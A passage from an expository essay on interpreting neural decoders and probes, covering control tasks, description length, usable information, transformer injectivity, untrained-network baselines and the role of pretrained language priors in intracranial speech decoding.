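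The two aims overlap. A device that depends on an accidental correlation may fail when the patient leaves the laboratory, so engineers also have reason to care where the information comes from. Baker and colleagues also cite research on monkeys which suggests that the activity patterns most suitable for controlling a device are largely ones the brain already produces. Those patterns are presumably well established because the brain uses them.

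### How much a successful decoder should change our minds

The dictum is about strong evidence, and there is a standard way to measure the strength of evidence. Suppose that a property is certainly present in the recorded activity, and the question is whether the system represents it ($R$) or whether it is merely present and unused ($M$). Let $D$ stand for successful decoding. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid D)}{P(M\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid R)}{P(D\mid M)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(M)}.$$

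The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how likely decoding would be to succeed if the system represented the property with how likely it would be to succeed if the property were present but not represented. The table shows three invented cases, each starting from even odds.

| Success if represented | Success if merely present | Likelihood ratio | Probability of representation after success | Probability after failure |
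|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% | 44% |

The decoder in the top row nearly always succeeds, so its success is almost no evidence of representation. The decoder in the middle row is less sensitive, but its success is much better evidence because it rarely succeeds on unused information. The bottom row resembles the brain scans of the macaque face patches, which often miss what the neurons represent. Failure there should hardly change anyone's mind, but if success is evidence for representation, failure must be at least slight evidence against it.

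Accuracy does not appear in the formula, so a very high score is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely if the system did not use the information. In the motion results, for example, the 86 percent accuracy in V1 may owe more to a bias in the response than to the neurons that encode direction. In these terms, the dictum amounts to a claim that the likelihood ratio is generally large. Ritchie and colleagues show that researchers often have no idea how large it is. That is enough to reject the dictum as a general rule, but the ratio may still be large in a particular well-designed experiment.

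The starting probability also matters, and evidence other than decoding can inform it. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* reports a current dispute about how much evidence neuroscientists should require before they posit a representation. Some participants want to know how later computations use the state, while Kenneth Aizawa argues that scientists can infer unseen states because those states explain behaviour. Before anyone records from the brain, we know that a person who can repeat a sentence must have kept track of its words somehow, but we don't know where or in what form.

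For neural networks, researchers can sometimes estimate how often decoding succeeds on unused information, because they can build a network that has never learned to use it. For example, a probe identified nearly every digit from the last layer of Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network. With a probe and a task like these, decoding is nearly certain to succeed whether or not the network represents the digit, so the same score from a trained network would belong in the top row of the table.

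## How flexible a decoder may be

Alain and Bengio's untrained network shows that a high score can come more from the input and the decoder than from anything a network has learned. Critics of decoding often complain more broadly that a flexible enough decoder can fit almost anything. This complaint combines two problems. A decoder with many weights can memorise its training examples, and one that combines its inputs in complicated ways can compute a property that the recorded system never computed. Testing on new data usually exposes memorising, but a decoder that computes the property itself can still get a perfect score.

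### Fitting any set of labels

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many sets of labels a linear decoder can fit. Suppose there are $N$ trials, each described by $d$ features, and each trial has one of two labels. There are $2^N$ ways to label the trials. A linear decoder fits a labelling perfectly if a flat boundary separates the two groups. Cover's count assumes that the trials are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. The number of labellings that a linear decoder can then fit is

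$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For four points in a plane, this gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one diagonal pair one label and the other pair the other label. With at most $d+1$ trials, the formula gives $2^N$, so the decoder can fit every labelling.

Intracranial studies often have more features than trials. With 100 electrodes and 20 time lags, the decoder has 2,000 features. If a patient hears 500 words, a linear decoder can fit all $2^{500}$ ways of giving them binary labels, including labels chosen by flipping a coin. With 4,002 words, it could still fit half of the possible labellings. A ridge penalty reduces this freedom by penalising large weights, but perfect accuracy on the training data is still almost worthless as evidence.

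Accuracy on held-out words shows whether a decoder has only memorized its training labels. A decoder trained on labels assigned by coin flip would get all 500 training words right but only about half of new words, because nothing it learned applies to them.

This safeguard fails if the same items appear in both the training and the test data. Suppose a patient hears ten words 50 times each, and the researcher trains a decoder on 40 repetitions of each word and tests it on the other ten. Even if the researcher gave each word an arbitrary label, any decoder that can tell the words apart would predict the labels of the held-out trials, because it would have memorised the label of each word. Probing studies constantly have this problem because common words recur throughout any collection of text.

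### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. They studied ELMo, a language network, using newspaper sentences labelled with 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and applied it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew "adverb", then every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. These labels follow no rule of English, so a probe has to learn them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

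$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which pass the activations through one or more hidden layers before predicting a label. All figures in the table are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
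| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy on real parts of speech by 0.1 points and on random labels by 21.6 points, so the extra flexibility went almost entirely into memorising. The linear probe also memorised, learning 71 percent of the random labels. Dropout, a popular way of restraining a probe by switching off random units during training, didn't help. With dropout, the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer (its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones) was still 4.1 points.

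Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes reached 97.2 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there, which helps to predict their parts of speech.

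Control-task accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the network's effect by replacing all the weights of the language network GPT-2 with random ones. The control-task accuracy of a multilayer probe fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent, and that of a linear probe from 48.8 to 35.8.

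The probable reason is that a probe must identify a word before it can apply the label it has memorised for it, and some activations make words easier to identify than others. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network. This matters little when researchers compare two probes on the same activations, as in the table, but more when they compare two networks, because a network that preserves word identity well will tend to have lower selectivity for that reason alone.

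Control tasks also need a large vocabulary. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend them from words to properties of whole sentences, since sentences rarely repeat. English, by contrast, has only a few dozen phonemes, so a decoder that recognises them could easily learn a random label for each one. Low selectivity would therefore not show that the decoder had failed to find phonemes in the recording.

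### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice knows the labels and wants to send them to Bob, who has only the activations. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, Alice can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A good probe makes the message short, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the message must also include the bits needed to give it to him.

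One of their two methods, online coding, covers this cost indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without using a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total length is

$$L=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_i}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{i-1}(z_j\mid h_j)},$$

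where $B_i$ is the set of examples in block $i$, $z_j$ and $h_j$ are the label and the activations of example $j$, and $p_{i-1}$ is the probability that the probe gives after training on the first $i-1$ blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each either noun or verb. Sending the first 100 takes 100 bits, one for each label. If a probe trained on those 100 always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, each of the other 900 takes about 0.15 bits, and the whole message takes about 237 bits. If the probe did no better than guessing until it had seen 800 examples, and then became equally good, the message would take about 830 bits, with the same final accuracy.

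Code length separates real labels from random ones much more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov used a two-layer probe on the same ELMo activations and control task. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent for the real labels and 91.9 percent for the random ones, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word-embedding layer, where each word has the same activations whatever its context, the probe was 93.7 percent accurate on the real labels and 96.3 percent on the random ones. The code was still much longer for the random labels, at 302 kilobits compared with 173.

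Voita and Titov's second method includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that add more to that length than they save. On ELMo's first layer, the probe for real parts of speech kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260. The method therefore finds a suitable size for the probe without a manual search. Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

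A short code shows that the activations and the labels have a regular relationship that a probe can find quickly. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues that found that when a property had a short code, the network's predictions tended to follow it. That is a reason to care about ease of extraction, though the network may still not use a property that is easy to extract.

### Computing a property the system never computed

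Phonetics provides a simple example of a decoder computing something new. The consonants p, b, t and d differ in voicing, because the vocal cords vibrate for b and d but not for p and t. They also differ in place of articulation, because the lips close for p and b, while the tongue touches the ridge behind the teeth for t and d. Suppose one recorded signal, $v$, is 1 for voiced sounds and 0 for voiceless ones, and another, $l$, is 1 for lip sounds and 0 for tongue sounds.

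A researcher now chooses a third property, the exclusive-or of the other two, which is 1 when exactly one of the signals is 1.

| Consonant | Voicing $v$ | Lips $l$ | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This property groups p with d and b with t, which is not a grouping that phoneticians use. But a decoder with two hidden units can compute it exactly:

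$$\max(0,\,v+l)-2\max(0,\,v+l-1).$$

This gives $2-2=0$ for b and $1-0=1$ for d. As long as the two signals stay reliable, the decoder will be 100 percent accurate on held-out words and speakers. This would be true even if no later stage of the brain or network ever combined the signals in this way.

A linear decoder cannot separate p and d from b and t. Its output, $w_1v+w_2l+c$, would have to be positive for p and d and negative for b and t. But the outputs for p and d add up to $w_1+w_2+2c$, and so do the outputs for b and t, so this sum would have to be both positive and negative. This labelling is one of the two that Cover's count excludes for the corners of a square.

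Control tasks and description length would not reveal a problem with the nonlinear decoder either. With only two hidden units, it is far too small to memorise random labels for thousands of words, so its selectivity would be high. It could also learn its rule from few examples, so its code would be short.

A larger decoder can do much more of the processing itself. If researchers could run a good speech recogniser on recordings from the auditory nerve, it would produce the words a person was hearing. This would not show that the nerve represents words, because the recogniser would have done processing that the listener's cortex normally does.

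Some mistakes made by Hewitt and Liang's probes may reflect such unwanted combinations. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct label, singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun into a category that ELMo's activations did not indicate.

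### When a state keeps everything

The exclusive-or example has a general counterpart in information theory. Let $x$ be an input, $Z$ any property of it, and $h=f(x)$ the state that the input produces. The data processing inequality states that computing something from $x$ cannot add information about $Z$:

$$I(Z;h)\le I(Z;x).$$

Now suppose that different inputs always produce different states. The function $f$ is then injective, and one can in principle recover the input from the state as $x=f^{-1}(h)$. The input is now itself something computed from the state, so the same inequality applies in the other direction and $I(Z;x)\le I(Z;h)$. Both inequalities can hold only if

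$$I(Z;h)=I(Z;x).$$

If a state is different for every input, it contains exactly as much information about every property of the input as the input itself does. A decoder with no limits could recover the input from the state and then compute the property. It would be equally accurate on every layer that keeps inputs distinct, including the layers of an untrained network, so we could not learn anything specific about any of these layers from the decoder's success.

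*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this situation is normal for decoder-only transformers, the type of language network behind most chatbots. These networks read text from left to right and predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For any two different prompts, the network's final state at the last token is almost certain to differ.

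Their proof treats the squared distance between the states for two prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, which is an especially strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. The researchers then show that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move a region of weights with positive volume into that set with no volume.

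The theorem assumes that the vocabulary and prompt length are finite, that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of steps of limited size, and that every component of the network is real-analytic. Common components such as the GELU activation function are real-analytic, but functions with a sharp corner are not. It is also possible to break injectivity deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

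The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state. Nearly all these prompts are gibberish, however, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared states when they compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several networks. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded state. It recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, but it requires the network's weights and its states at every position.

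Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a network, the failure is not due to missing information. They also think their result gives probing a sound foundation. The result supports treating failure as weak evidence, but it also makes success less informative. If the state is certain to contain every property of the prompt, decoding one of them cannot show that the network represents that property in particular. The theorem also holds for untrained networks, so this completeness does not depend on what a network has learned.

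Brain recordings, by contrast, are not invertible, because many different sounds could produce the same high-gamma power at a few dozen contacts, particularly once noise is added. How much information about speech survives is therefore an empirical question, and a powerful decoder is a sensible way to answer it. Akbari and colleagues' deep network, combined with a vocoder, produced much more intelligible digits than their linear decoder with a spectrogram. This suggests that the recordings contained information that the simpler method missed, although the more complex method may also have drawn on what it had learned about speech in general.

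### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against preferring simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and a linguistic property. A probe's cross-entropy loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, and the bound falls short by the average divergence between the probe's predictions and the true probabilities. Better probes make this gap smaller, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

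On this view, Hewitt and Liang present a false choice when they ask whether a probe has found linguistic structure or merely learned the task. A probe that learns to predict parts of speech from activations has shown that the activations contain that information. Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract.

The argument is valid if the researcher wants to know the amount of information. But Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT, the language network mentioned earlier, gives every word in every sentence a distinct set of activations, and they point out that these activations then contain just as much information about grammar as the original sentence. They admit that probing for such information may therefore not be well grounded, and they call for a more precise definition of ease of extraction.

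They also propose a better use for strong probes. A control function $c$ removes part of the information in the activations, and the gain is the amount lost:

$$\mathcal{G}=I(Z;h)-I(Z;c(h)).$$

The control function replaced each word's activations with a fixed embedding of that word, which removed everything BERT had taken from context. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT than for the control in only five of eleven languages. Most words usually have the same part of speech in different sentences, so a probe can do well at this task with little or no context. For the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate was higher for BERT in every language, but by at most 12 percent.

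The true gain can't be negative, because $c(h)$ contains no information that $h$ lacks. A negative estimate must come from an imperfect probe. So even when researchers aim to use the strongest probe, their results depend on which probe they manage to train. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later found that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent as ways of choosing a probe, provided the control is random.

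### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition of information that takes the decoder's limits into account. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of decoders that an observer is able to use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about a property is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in the family can reach:

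$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Z\mid h)\right].$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing the state reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Z)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h).$$

If the family includes every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If the family is smaller, usable information can be much lower. In the consonant example, with p, b, t and d equally common, the two signals contain 1 bit of information about the exclusive-or. For linear decoders with a softmax output, the usable information is 0 bits, because the best such decoder always gives both answers a probability of one half. A linear boundary could still classify three of the four consonants correctly, so accuracy can be above chance even when usable information is zero.

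The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which creates usable information for an ordinary reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that computing features from text adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

Xu and colleagues show that usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that the best linear prediction explains, when the decoders are linear and predict a continuous quantity with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise. So researchers who report how much of a spectrogram's variance a linear decoder explains are already measuring usable information for linear decoders.

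Small decoder families also have a statistical advantage. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the likely error in estimating usable information from a finite sample, and this limit grows with the complexity of the family. With 15 minutes of recordings, a study can estimate the information usable by a linear decoder far more reliably than the total mutual information.

The definition lets the researcher choose the family of decoders. The claim that linear decoders can use the information is precise, but it is relevant to representation only if there is reason to think the system's own later stages resemble linear decoders.

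### Untrained networks as a baseline

Restricting the decoder to linear functions only partly prevents it from benefiting from irrelevant computation. Suppose the recording in the consonant example included a third signal, active only for b, which equals the product $vl$. A linear decoder could then compute the exclusive-or as $v+l-2vl$. A layer of units with random weights will often provide such products by accident, so a property can become linearly readable even if neither training nor evolution favoured it.

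Researchers who study networks can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained copy. The results depend a lot on how much of the network they randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and ran them through an untrained network that combined each word with its context. A linear probe still labelled the part of speech correctly for 96.3 percent of words, compared with 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov also kept the embeddings but used another set of parts of speech. Their probe's accuracy was 95.7 percent with random upper layers and 97.8 percent with trained ones. The difference in description length was larger, with 294 kilobits for the random layers and 192 for the trained ones.

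When Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, including its embeddings, a multilayer probe's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 47.9 percent. This comparison tests what all of the training adds. If the trained embeddings were kept and only the later layers randomised, it would test what training those layers adds to the information about each word already in the embeddings.

Li and colleagues also tried a method that has no separate probe. They placed a sequence of trainable vectors before the text and adjusted them until GPT-2 itself produced the correct label. This method labelled 94.3 percent of words correctly on trained GPT-2 but only 13.1 percent on the randomised network, barely better than always choosing the most common label. By this control, the method learned almost nothing on its own and ranked first of the three they tested. The other standard control ranked it last, because trained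 GPT-2 also learned 74.5 percent of the random control labels with this method, which gave it the lowest selectivity.

Researchers can't randomise the connections in a patient's auditory cortex, so the nearest equivalent is to apply the same decoder to the sound itself, or to a simulation of the ear's response to it. If a linear decoder identifies vowels as well from a spectrogram as from cortical recordings, its success with the recordings doesn't show that the cortex has made vowels easier to decode.

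### What justifies a linear decoder

The usual justification for using a linear decoder on brain recordings is that a single neuron adds up weighted inputs, which is only roughly true. A linear decoder can also give any contact a negative weight, whereas the neurons that carry signals between distant parts of cortex mostly excite their targets. Subtracting one region's activity from another's therefore generally takes more than one step, because it requires additional inhibitory neurons.

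Whether a decoder counts as linear also depends on how researchers describe the signal and the target. High-gamma power is a nonlinear function of the voltage at an electrode, and the modulation energy that Pasley and colleagues decoded is a nonlinear function of the spectrogram. Modulation energy suited fast changes in the sound better than the spectrogram did. A linear decoder may therefore fail only because the researcher described the sound in an unsuitable way.

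Linear decoders are easier to justify for artificial networks, at least in the final layer. Many networks make their final prediction by multiplying the last activations by a matrix and applying a softmax, which is what a linear probe does. At earlier layers, the next stage usually begins with a matrix multiplication too, so one of its units could compute any weighted sum that a linear probe can. But many units then apply a nonlinear function, and later layers combine their outputs. A property that a linear probe misses at one layer may therefore still be available to the network.

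Transformers complicate this because the components that combine information from different words, called attention heads, don't compute a single weighted sum. For two words with activations $r_i$ and $r_j$, an attention head computes

$$\alpha_{ij}=(K r_i)^{\mathsf T} Q r_j,$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are matrices that the network learns. This multiplies features of one word by features of the other, so a head can detect relations that a linear probe of either word would miss.

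In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the state. They built a probe with the structure of an attention head, gave it new matrices $K$ and $Q$, and trained it to predict, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. They estimated that an English sentence carries an average of 31.2 bits of information about these dependencies. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, or 90 percent, and 25.5 and 27.7 bits from two related networks. It extracted far less from an untrained network. When they forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as some earlier probes in effect had, the best result fell to 23 bits.

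A probe with the same form as an attention head is the best-justified decoder considered here, because the network's own design determines the family of decoders. But it shows only what an attention head could extract. When Pimentel and colleagues used the attention weights that BERT had actually learned, no head produced anything close to a grammatical tree. BERT may still use grammatical structure, since several heads might compute it together. Even an ideally chosen probe doesn't show whether it does.

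Linear probes are also easy to train and tend to be more selective than multilayer probes. However, Hewitt and Liang found that multilayer probes predicted grammatical links between words more accurately, even after they had adjusted all the probes for selectivity. Some of that information was apparently unavailable to the simpler probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a property encoded in a very nonlinear way can have high total information but little usable information.

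### One electrode contact at a time

For intracranial recordings, researchers can restrict the decoder further by giving it the signal from only one contact. Truel, Nabe and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Wise SEEG Decoding Reveals Sustained and Spatially Distributed Phoneme Representations*, did this with two French-speaking patients, each with more than 150 contacts. They trained linear decoders on natural speech recorded over several days to tell apart pairs of phonetic classes, such as vowels made at the front and back of the mouth. Each contact had separate decoders, trained on windows of activity 50 to 500 milliseconds long at many times before and after the start of each phoneme.

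A single-contact decoder can't subtract one contact's noise from another's, exploit small differences between distant regions, or compute an exclusive-or from signals that reach two separate contacts. If it succeeds, the information must be present in the activity near that contact. Truel and colleagues decoded phonetic contrasts from many regions in both patients, and estimated that the information lasted 340 to 500 milliseconds, whereas a typical phoneme lasts 70 to 120 milliseconds.

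The restriction is only spatial, so the decoder can still weight different moments within its window. Each contact also pools the activity of many neurons, so the decoder may use a combination of signals that no single neuron receives. The researchers tested so many contacts, contrasts and times that some decoders would do well by chance. To reduce this risk, they kept only decoders whose accuracy stayed above a threshold for a set duration. The study had only two patients, so it is hard to know how far the regional pattern applies to other people.

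The method will also miss information that a decoder could recover only by combining contacts, for instance by using one contact to cancel noise in another. Failure to decode information from a single contact is therefore weak evidence that the region lacks it.

### Probing practice in 2025 and 2026

Most of these controls are now standard advice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting control-task results and using the least flexible probe that works. They also advise comparing probes with ones trained on random activations, repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits, and testing separately whether the network uses the property. They consider probes suitable for showing that information is present and for suggesting hypotheses, but not for showing that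 a network uses a property or lacks one. Description length is also still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

Recent studies often avoid relying on one probe's absolute accuracy. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied networks that answer questions about pictures after generating extra internal states meant to hold visual information. In the standard version of the network, a linear probe predicted the answer with 69.1 percent accuracy from the state that produces the answer, but with only 32.5 percent accuracy from the last of the extra states. The researchers used the same kind of probe on both states, so its flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Corrupting the extra states changed the network's accuracy on the main test by at most about four percentage points.

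Statistical tests also have to account for the probe's ability to fit chance patterns. One way is to shuffle the labels repeatedly and retrain the probe each time, which measures how well the whole procedure performs when the labels carry no information. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compared this with a test that keeps the trained probe fixed and only resamples the items. In simulations with no real effect, the fixed-probe test produced false positives up to 9 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the probe was retrained.

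Braun then used linear probes to check whether language networks had seen particular test questions during training. A probe can separate two sets of questions by differences in wording, so Braun estimated how much of its accuracy came from wording and subtracted it. One comparison gave a p-value of 0.0075, normally considered significant. But the estimated correction varied considerably depending on how Braun divided the data. Allowing for that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reported no evidence that the networks had seen the questions.

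## What a decoder adds from its own prior knowledge

Many recent decoders contain a language network or speech generator pretrained on large amounts of text or audio, so some of the information they use comes from neither the recording nor the experiment's training data. These parts can turn a weak or ambiguous signal into a fluent sentence. Control tasks do not measure their contribution, because arbitrary labels test only what a decoder can learn during the experiment.

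### Combining a recording with a prior

Suppose a decoder has to choose a word $w$ on the basis of a recording $r$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(w\mid r)=\log P(r\mid w)+\log P(w)-\log P(r).$$

The log likelihood, $\log P(r\mid w)$, measures how well the recording fits the word. The log prior, $\log P(w)$, measures how probable the word was before anyone looked at the recording. The last term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the choice.

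Suppose the recording fits "sip" and "zip" equally well, but "sip" is 20 times as likely in this context. The likelihoods cancel and the odds stay at 20 to 1, so the decoder gives "sip" a probability of 20/21, or about 95 percent, and outputs it. If the prior is accurate, the decoder will be right about 95 percent of the time in such cases. But the recording contributed nothing to the choice, and the decoder will be wrong every time the patient hears "zip".

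A strong prior can also hide information in the recording. If the prior favoured "sip" by 20 to 1 and the recording favoured "zip" by 4 to 1, the combined odds would still favour "sip" by 5 to 1. Someone who looked only at the output would not know that the brain activity distinguished the two words.

Harding derives a lower bound on information from a probe's loss, and this bound corrects for the prior. When "sip" is 20 times as common as the other word, the initial uncertainty is only 0.28 bits. A decoder that always gives "sip" a probability of 95 percent has an expected loss of 0.28 bits, so the bound, which is the difference between the two, is zero. The correction requires an estimate of the initial uncertainty, which is hard to obtain for whole sentences, so the practical alternative is to measure how well the decoder does without brain data.

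Human listeners also use context, so a patient who heard an unclear consonant might well perceive "sip". But the decoder learned its probabilities from other data, and it would output "sip" whether or not the patient had perceived it.

Decoders for people with paralysis often include an explicit language prior. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs on recordings from the motor cortex of people attempting to speak. In the first, an encoder estimates the probability of each phoneme. A simple language model, which predicts each word from the previous four, then assembles candidate sentences, and a larger language network re-scores them. In the second, a language network trained on audio and text writes the sentence directly from the encoder's output. Both designs started from the same pretrained encoder,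 but the word error rate on the same benchmark was 6.35 percent for the first and 15.67 percent for the second. Both decoded the same brain activity, so the difference comes entirely from the decoders.

### A speech decoder made of pretrained parts

Li and colleagues used pretrained networks at nearly every step when they reconstructed heard speech with a word error rate of 18.9 percent. Nine patients with dense ECoG grids each listened to about 20 minutes of English sentences. The researchers randomly split each patient's trials into 70 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They then decoded the high-gamma signal in two separate ways.

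The acoustic pathway is designed to recover the sound. The researchers started with wav2vec 2.0, a network that converts speech into 768 numbers fifty times a second. They trained a generator to turn those numbers back into sound, using 960 hours of recorded speech and no brain data. For each patient, they then trained a smaller network, called an adaptor, to predict the numbers from brain activity. The generator turned these predictions into speech.

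The linguistic pathway is meant to recover the words. A second adaptor predicts them in sequence, and each prediction can depend on the words already chosen as well as on the recording. Parler-TTS, a text-to-speech system, then converts the sequence to speech. The adaptor has about 10 million adjustable weights, while Parler-TTS has about 880 million weights that the researchers left unchanged.

In the last stage, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the linguistic pathway's output. CosyVoice 2.0 then converts the transcript to speech in a voice cloned from the acoustic pathway's output.

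| Output | Word error rate | Phoneme error rate | Spectrogram $R^2$ | Listeners' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic pathway | 74.6% | 28.1% | 0.793 | 2.88 |
| Linguistic pathway | 17.7% | 11.0% | 0.627 | 4.82 |
| Whole system | 18.9% | 12.0% | 0.824 | 3.96 |

Listeners rated the linguistic pathway's speech higher than the sentences the patients had heard, which scored 4.23. Li and colleagues explain that the original recordings are decades old and noisy, while Parler-TTS was trained on cleaner modern speech. The rating therefore mostly measures the quality of Parler-TTS's speech synthesis.

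The difference in word error rate is harder to interpret. Both pathways used the same recordings, but the acoustic pathway got three words in four wrong. The linguistic adaptor may have done better because it was trained to identify words, and so used information in the recordings that the acoustic adaptor did not. Or it may have learned which words tend to follow one another. The error rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

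The $R^2$ values are not comparable with the much lower average correlation of 0.28 that Pasley and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues used Whisper to find the words in each reconstruction, cut out the silences, and stretched or compressed each spoken segment to match the original, which removed most timing errors. They then squared the correlation between the two spectrograms. The linguistic pathway scored 0.627 even though Parler-TTS received only words, presumably because two people who say the same word produce similar spectrograms.

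The whole system scored higher than the acoustic pathway, although its last stage, a voice-cloning model, receives only a transcript and a voice sample. Any detail in the output beyond these inputs must come from what the model learned in training. The researchers had also adjusted the model using the training sentences.

It's not entirely clear what the last stage received. The researchers write in their results that the voice sample came from the acoustic pathway, but in their methods they call it a "linguistic speech reference". They also write in the methods that Whisper transcribes "the original speech" to provide the text. If that meant the sentence played to the patient, the final word error rate would not depend on the brain recordings. The wording is probably just loose, because the final output has slightly more word errors than the linguistic pathway's output, as one would expect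 if the text came from that pathway.

### How well the speech decoder's checks work

A reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked for evidence that the decoder's performance came from the neural signals and not the generators. Li and colleagues responded by replacing brain recordings with random noise. In the acoustic pathway, they replaced the first half of the recording, the second half, or all of it, and $R^2$ dropped in the part they replaced. This is good evidence that the acoustic pathway's output follows the recording from moment to moment.

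Li and colleagues tested the linguistic pathway, which supplies the words, less thoroughly. They told the reviewers that pure noise produced incoherent word sequences or no meaningful words, but they gave no error rates. The reviewer had also suggested replacing only the second half of a sentence. Li and colleagues did not try this on the linguistic pathway because, they said, they had not trained Parler-TTS. But they had trained the adaptor that chooses the words, and the test would have shown whether it tends to complete a sentence from its opening.

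Pure noise is also a fairly easy test to pass. A decoder trained on brain recordings may fail on noise simply because noise is unlike its training data. A real recording of a different sentence would be a harder test.

Even so, a prior alone could hardly produce a word error rate of 18.9 percent on new sentences, because the prior contains no information about which sentence the patient heard. The recording must at least narrow the choice, but it's unclear by how much. A decoder with a list of 499 possible sentences would need only about 9 bits from the recording to pick the right one and get every word right.

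Li and colleagues also checked whether the decoder had memorised its training vocabulary. Of the 219 different words in the test sentences, 92 (42 percent) had not appeared in training. In the sentences the decoder got entirely right, 55.0 percent of the words had appeared in training, compared with 51.9 percent in the sentences it decoded worst. The researchers conclude that the decoder generalises.

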